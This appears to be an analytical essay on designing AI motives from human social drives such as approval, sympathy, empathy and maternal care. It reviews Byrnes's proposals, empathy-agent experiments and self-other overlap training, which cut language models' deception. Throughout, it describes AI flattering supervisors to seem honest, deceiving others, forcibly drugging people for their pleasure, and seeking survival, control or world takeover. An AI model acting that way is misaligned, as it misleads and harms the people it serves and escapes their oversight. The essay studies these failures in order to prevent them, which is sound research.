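Evidence from autism hints that the wish for approval can vary separately from generosity. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) gave about ten autistic adults and a similar number of non-autistic people repeated chances to donate to charity. The non-autistic participants gave more when somebody was watching. The autistic participants also gave, but being watched made no difference. The sample was tiny, and many autistic people care a lot about what others think of them. The autistic participants were also unusually able. In a 2020 US survey of eight-year-olds, 38 per cent of the autistic children with recorded test results had an IQ of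 70 or below. Most scored higher, so unusual social drives are compatible with ordinary intelligence, but the survey can't show whether such drives sometimes hold learning back.

Williams syndrome is the closest human example to a mind with a harmful drive left out. People with it are missing about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7, and they are typically very friendly, even to strangers. Ovsanna Leyfer and colleagues (2006) found that 54 per cent of 119 children with the syndrome had a specific phobia, but few were afraid of social situations. In a 2010 experiment by Andreia Santos and colleagues, 20 children with the syndrome showed no clear racial bias when they matched good and bad descriptions to pictures of people, although they held the usual gender stereotypes. If larger studies confirm this, some prejudices may depend on a fear of strangers that a mind can function without.

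However, people with Williams syndrome have an average IQ of 50 to 60, so we can learn little from them about highly capable minds. Their trust in strangers also makes them easy to exploit. None of these conditions removes one drive without affecting the rest of the brain.

### Drives that do good and harm together

Some drives may have good and bad effects that cannot be separated. According to Byrnes, Approval Reward makes people both follow norms and seek status. Weakening the drive would not separate these effects. Suppose the office assistant expects 3 units of approval for claiming a colleague's idea as its own and 2 for giving the colleague credit. Halving the drive's strength reduces these to 1.5 and 1, so the assistant still claims the idea.

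Weakening a drive changes the choice only if something else competes with it. If the assistant also has an aversion to lying worth 0.8, then with the wish for approval at full strength, stealing the idea is worth 2.2 and giving credit is worth 2, so the assistant steals it. At half strength, stealing is worth 0.7 and giving credit is worth 1, so the assistant gives credit. But any reasons for being punctual and keeping promises that came from the wish for approval are also half as strong.

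Designers could instead choose whose approval matters to the machine. Byrnes suggests that software that recognises people in video could restrict the machine's admiration to particular individuals. Parents can't control whom their teenagers admire in this way. Restricting the machine's admiration would help if the chosen people noticed and disliked stolen ideas, but it would also give the machine a strong reason to mislead them.

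*Bounded Alignment* argues that some dangerous drives are part of intelligence. According to the paper, a generally intelligent agent needs its own drives, rooted in self-preservation, which leads to others such as avoiding risk and seeking dominance. Even a robot nursing assistant would need imagination and independence to cope with unexpected events, and these would also let it deceive and disobey. The paper therefore recommends aiming only for behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time.

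The point about abilities is convincing, but the point about dominance is less so. An animal that wants to survive may gain by dominating its rivals because food is scarce. A machine with a secure supply of electricity may not have that reason to dominate. If it did learn to dominate others because doing so was rewarded, engineers could change the rewards, as they could for the reinforcement learners that formed hierarchies.

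### Sympathy and approval without spite

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* applies selective copying to Byrnes's four social rewards. Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out their two hostile versions, which make an enemy's suffering or annoyance pleasant. The simplest way to do this is to fix the friend-or-enemy switch, f, at a positive value. Byrnes suspects that the friendly and hostile rewards depend on different groups of cells in the hypothalamus, which would make them separable, but in his theory sympathy and approval come from a single circuit.

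Hostility may help people cooperate. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play a game in groups of four whose members changed every round. Everyone did well if all four contributed to a common fund, but each player did better by contributing nothing. In one version, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member of their group. Although they would never meet that person again, 84 per cent punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed little, and contributions rose. Anger seems to have been part of the reason they punished, so a machine without it might let people cheat.

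Byrnes isn't worried by this. A machine can oppose bullies because it cares about their victims and can plan ahead, without wanting the bullies to suffer. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a sympathetic player would have reason to spend 1 unit if doing so made a cheat contribute to the next group.

But if the switch is always positive, the machine is also rewarded when people enjoy cruelty. Suppose ten people enjoy watching an eleventh being humiliated. Each spectator's pleasure is 0.1 and the victim's is −0.8. If the machine considers everyone a friend and pays equal attention to all of them, its total reward is 1 − 0.8, or +0.2, so it has a reason to let the humiliation continue. Most people would stop sympathising with the spectators. Setting f to zero for anyone who enjoys cruelty would change the total to −0.8 without making the machine want the spectators to suffer. The designers would then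 need a reliable way to detect cruelty, and the machine might learn to see cruelty in people whose wishes were inconvenient.

Leaving out an emotion could also damage sympathy. In Byrnes's theory, people recognise a feeling in others partly through concepts they learned from having that feeling themselves. A machine that had never felt spite might misread a spiteful person. Byrnes considers giving the machine a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training. Alternatively, the machine could learn about emotions by watching people, and engineers could then find and label the relevant concepts inside it. No one yet has a complete enough theory of human emotions to know which labels the machine would need.

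### Kindness against people's wishes

A machine with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel good, whether or not they wanted its help. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Suppose someone's pleasure level is normally 0.3, and the drug raises it to 1 after an hour of struggle at −0.5. If reward adds up hour by hour, the machine gets 24 × 0.3 = 7.2 for leaving the person alone for a day and 23 − 0.5 = 22.5 for drugging them by force. The person's refusal affects the total only by making one hour unpleasant.

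A machine with Sympathy Reward but no Approval Reward might be quite easy to build by accident. Byrnes notes that a system could develop Sympathy Reward by watching videos of people, but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is thinking about the machine. To develop Approval Reward, it would have to interact with people who responded to what it did.

Even then, approval from the person on the table wouldn't solve the problem, because once drugged, they might be delighted with the machine. Byrnes therefore relies on pride, which in his theory grows out of Approval Reward. People who take pride in respecting others' choices dislike seeing themselves as people who drug others against their will, even if the victims would thank them afterwards.

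Pride would prevent forced treatment only if its penalty continued for as long as the treatment did, or if the machine ruled out such treatment whatever the gain. A single penalty of, say, 1,000 when the machine first overrides someone's wishes would not stop a machine willing to wait for later gains. Forced treatment gains 15.3 on the first day and 16.8 on every later day, so the total gain exceeds the penalty by the sixtieth day.

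Byrnes argues that some balance must exist. If Sympathy Reward is extremely weak, it does nothing, and if it is extremely strong, it overwhelms every other motive, so at some strength in between it should matter without taking over. This is reasonable, but the safe range might be very narrow, and it might move as the machine discovers more effective ways to produce pleasure.

### Two ways to become proud of honesty

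Byrnes looks at how people come to be proud of anything, because engineers can't just write "be proud of honesty" into the code. One of his examples is a man who prides himself on knowing about wine. In what Byrnes calls the person-first pathway, the man's friends or heroes admire wine experts, so he becomes one to win their admiration and later enjoys imagining that admiration. In the desire-first pathway, he already loves wine, so people who know a lot about it excite him and he starts to admire them. He then feels proud of being someone they would admire.

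Byrnes thinks the person-first pathway is risky for honesty. Suppose the machine wants the approval of a supervisor called Hugh. Over 100 conversations that please Hugh, it tells him the truth in 90 and a flattering falsehood in 10. Honesty explains 90 of the successes, whereas seeming honest explains all 100, so a learner that looks for whatever leads to approval will tend to settle on seeming honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the machine comes across.

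For the desire-first pathway, the machine would need to dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. It would then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself. Any capable agent has practical reasons to avoid confusion, but those reasons don't guarantee that it will be honest with others. The pride is supposed to make it honest. Byrnes believes he became so scrupulous about honesty in roughly this way, and would like to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that tells people what it has worked out even if they dislike the answer.

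The weakest point is the step from enjoying the truth to sharing it. Plenty of people love solving problems and keep the answers to themselves, and some gifted scientists have faked data. Byrnes also admits the mechanism is unclear. He used to think it relied on people wrongly assuming that others share their interests, but a very intelligent machine would soon correct that mistake. He now leans towards thinking it relies on a kind of interference between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, which might survive greater intelligence. He grants that nobody who started from the engineering problem would propose anything so convoluted.

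In a simple test, researchers could build two agents that both want a listener's approval, and also reward one of them for reducing its own uncertainty. The listener would at first welcome accurate reports and later prefer comforting ones. If the curious agent kept telling the truth for longer than the other, that would give some support to the desire-first pathway.

### When should its values stop changing?

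Even if the designers got the machine's values right by the end of training, they would still have to decide whether those values should keep changing. Byrnes raised the same problem about honesty, where a machine can go wrong whether or not it keeps learning from a signal.

Suppose the machine learned to avoid cruelty by observing signs of distress. If this learning continued, the machine would learn that a cruel act was harmless when a brain implant hid the victim's distress. If the learning stopped, the machine might later discover that some computer programs can suffer, but feel nothing about their suffering.

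Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about values in general. If designers leave the machine free to change its belief that torture is wrong, they can't be sure what it will want after centuries of new ideas. If they make the belief permanent, they rule out moral progress on that subject and may make the machine brittle, because a rule stated in today's concepts might not make sense in later ones.

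Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but says this doesn't prove the problem can't be solved, since humanity faces the same choice without AI. He leans towards letting values keep changing, as people do, and trusting the machine to protect what it cares about. The comparison with people is less reassuring than it sounds because millions of others can object when one person's values go wrong, whereas a single dominant machine would be relying on its own judgment to notice. Byrnes would postpone part of the problem by having the machine advise people before anyone deploys radical new technology. This is only a partial solution, because thinking about philosophy could also change the machine's concepts.

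### Machines with built-in empathy

Researchers have already built small agents with some form of empathy, and the clearest lesson so far is that an agent can know about another's need without caring about it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes simple agents that learned to keep their own internal states in balance and could share food. Seeing that a partner was hungry did not by itself make them share. They shared reliably only when the researchers linked their internal states, so that one agent's hunger also disturbed the other. Agents that had this link and could also see the partner's need shared more selectively. The psychopathic offenders in Meffert's study had a similar gap between what they could understand and what moved them.

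Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built a brain-inspired model of this kind of shared feeling. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose network first learns to connect its own negative emotions with their outward signs. When the agent sees the same signs in another agent, its own emotion neurons become active. This lowers a simulated dopamine signal, and the agent gets a reward for relieving the other's distress. The researchers could adjust the agent's empathy by inhibiting some of those neurons.

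In one task, an agent on its way to a goal could turn back to help another in distress. With empathy at 95 per cent, it helped in every episode after training. At 70 per cent it helped in five to nine of every ten, and at 20 per cent or below it never helped. Agents with intermediate levels of empathy helped mainly when the detour was short.

Zhao and colleagues also tested three agents in a field with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gave every agent 6 points but took 4 from the agent that cleared it, so that agent gained 2 while the others each gained 6 without doing any work. The researchers compared their model with four others, including a standard reinforcement learner (DQN) and one that estimates how it would fare in another agent's position (Empathic DQN).

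| Method | Snowdrifts cleared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| DQN | 4.28 |
| Empathic DQN | 4.59 |
| Agents averse to unequal rewards | 6.2 |
| Agents that share their rewards | 6.71 |
| Brain-inspired empathy | 8.5 |

This is a clear improvement, but how much of it comes from empathy is unclear. With its empathy set to zero, the brain-inspired model cleared only 0.3 snowdrifts, far fewer than DQN, even though clearing one brings a profit, so the two systems evidently differ in other ways. The researchers also designed the reward to put altruism ahead of the agent's own task. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism can carry out this priority, but not that empathy alone would produce it.

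Empathy made the agents easy to deceive. When another agent faked distress half the time, the empathic agent made 63 pointless rescues alongside 124 real ones, and reached its own goal in only 4 of 10 trials. The pointless rescues stopped once the empathic agent could check whether the other was really in danger. The researchers acknowledge that a cleverer deception would be harder to detect.

### Saving a child from a vat

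Another experiment from Zeng's group is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) put an agent in a small grid with a goal, some vats and sometimes a trapped person. The agent got 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for each step. It got no points for a rescue and lost none for breaking a vat.

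To give the agent a reason to care, the researchers trained it to estimate how valuable each position would be under many randomly chosen rewards. A free agent can reach more of these imaginary rewards than one stuck in a vat. The agent could fall into a vat itself and so learn what being trapped meant. It then received extra reward for actions that improved the other person's position by this measure, and a penalty for actions that reduced its own future possibilities.

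| What the agent was rewarded for | Rescues when the vat blocked its way | Rescues when the vat was off its route | Empty vats left whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 98.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Goal and avoiding damage | 0.3% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Goal and empathy | 100% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The agent in the first row had no concern for anyone, but it rescued the person almost every time because the vat was in its way. Only the second layout showed that it didn't care. Tests of empathy therefore need cases where helping takes the agent away from its own goal.

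The combined rewards worked well in these layouts but less well in another layout without a trapped person. There, the full agent left only two thirds of the vats whole, compared with half for the agent rewarded only for achieving its goal. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple and that their method doesn't require the agent to understand morality.

Their measure of welfare improves on Byrnes's Sympathy Reward because it depends on what the other person is able to do, not on how much pleasure they feel. Someone strapped to a table can do very little, so an agent using this measure would have no reason to strap anyone down. But it would also smash a vat to free a child who was hiding inside for fun. The agent doesn't know what the other person wants, and it couldn't learn this from either measure.

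### Treating others like oneself

Researchers at the company AE Studio have tried to reduce deception by making a network process other people more like the way it processes itself (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, 2024). They took the idea from studies of empathy. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than usual between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's distress, while people with psychopathic traits show less.

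The researchers gave language models pairs of prompts that were nearly identical. In one, the model planned to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar named Bob planned the theft and the model had to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduced the difference between the network's internal activity in the two cases:

loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

Here A_self and A_other are the activity at one layer of the network. In the main test scenario, the model's goal was to have a valuable object for itself, and Bob asked which room the object was in. An answer that sent Bob to the room with the cheap object counted as deceptive. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training, including in two new scenarios.

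| Model | Burglar | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 99.7 | 98.8 → 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 6.6 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 → 2.7 | 99.6 → 0 | 100 → 0.5 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training hardly changed their scores on a test of general ability. After training, the two smaller models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own with 100 per cent accuracy, and the largest could do so with 95 per cent accuracy.

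These are large effects from little training, but they don't establish that the models became honest. Someone planning to steal a vase would choose the room with the vase for themselves. Training a model to treat Bob's case the same way could teach it to name the room with the valuable object whoever is asking, which is always the honest answer in the burglar scenario. A better test would have Bob ask where the cheap object was, or ask about something the model would prefer to hide for a different reason.

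The measurements of overlap are also puzzling. In Gemma, deception fell by more than 90 percentage points, but the average difference across one major type of layer did not change. The average difference did fall in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Mistral's failure on the treasure hunt shows that a model can stop deceiving in one story and keep deceiving in another.

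Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned points by luring a partner to the wrong landmark. After training for overlap, it behaved much more like an honest agent, even though deception still earned points. Greater overlap might therefore counteract a harmful incentive without removing it. The researchers acknowledge that self-deception could undermine the method, since a model that believed its own falsehood would have nothing to hide from itself. They have not yet tested the method on models trained to conceal their intentions over a long period.

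### Should AI have maternal instincts?

The human drive that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, most wants to copy in AI is a mother's care for her baby. Fortune (2025) reported that he told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent will soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He argued that people could not dominate such an agent, so they would need it to care about them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

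According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said that he didn't know how to build such an instinct. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he responds to the worry that a machine could rewrite itself. He argues that an AI that cared about people wouldn't want to stop caring, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because that would be bad for the baby. This is a good argument about deliberate changes, but a mind can also change by accident or through experience. In Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, Hinton says more cautiously that "most" AI mothers would keep the instinct. He has suggested that other advanced AIs would have to restrain any that turned against people.

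Maternal care is also less gentle than the comparison implies. A ewe learns to recognise her own lamb within hours of its birth and then butts other lambs away. Nursing mice attack intruders that they would otherwise tolerate. An AI that copied the instinct closely might protect its own users at everyone else's expense. A baby also has only limited control over its mother, since it can make her get up at night but can't refuse a vaccination. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", but many people worry about being unable to dismiss a machine. The same article criticises the idea as sexist.

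Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was describing a simpler version of what LeCun had long proposed. LeCun would design AI so that it can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within built-in limits. The two most important limits would be empathy and submission to humans, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over. These limits would function as instincts do in animals.

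Making deference a separate requirement would give people more control than Hinton's motherly AI would. But deference can conflict with empathy, as when someone orders the machine to hurt another person or refuses help that would save their life. LeCun's plan also needs a way to compute empathy, which Byrnes and Zeng's group are still trying to find. A rule against hitting pedestrians needs only a good pedestrian detector, but nobody has a comparable way to detect whether an action is kind.

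### Giving a machine goals directly

Designers could leave out human drives altogether and instead give a machine the goal they want it to have. A machine that wanted only to design a better solar cell would not protect its pride or resent rivals. Byrnes thinks both this approach and building in human-like social drives deserve research, because nobody knows whether either will work. He is more hopeful about social drives, since humans prove that they sometimes produce decent behaviour.

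He objects to direct goals mainly because engineers know how to install only fairly simple ones. A machine built to please people with its answers now will flatter them, and one built to please them in the long run may seize control and alter their minds. The goal people really want, perhaps for the machine to do what they would choose if they were wiser, is too complicated to turn into a reward function. A narrow goal such as curing cancer might be safer, but it would not stop another developer from building a dangerous machine.

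A reader of Byrnes's post suggested making AI averse to risk, an idea that William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed. Suppose a sure payment of $500 is worth 0.9 to the AI and ruling the world is worth only 1. A rebellion with an even chance of success is worth 0.5, so the AI prefers to work for the money. Byrnes replied that the same caution would lead the AI to tell people what they want to hear. An honest but unwelcome plan that people would accept half the time would be worth 0.45 to the AI, while a reassuring plan they were sure to accept would be worth 0.9. The proposal could still work for tasks where people can check the answer before they pay.

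Language models weaken the objection that complicated goals can't be installed. They learn usable concepts of honesty and consent from human text, and developers train them to follow written principles that use these words. This training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the principles when they conflict with something else it has learned to pursue, as Howe and Carroll's experiments on motivated reasoning showed. But a designer may not need to copy a circuit from the hypothalamus to steer a machine towards honesty.

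Carlsmith doubts that safe motives have to resemble human ones. In his view, they only need to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations an AI meets. An AI might refuse to seize power because of a rule that isn't based on human feelings such as pride or shame. Such a rule could have loopholes, but so could a human-like aversion, since people who would never steal from a shop sometimes cheat on their taxes.
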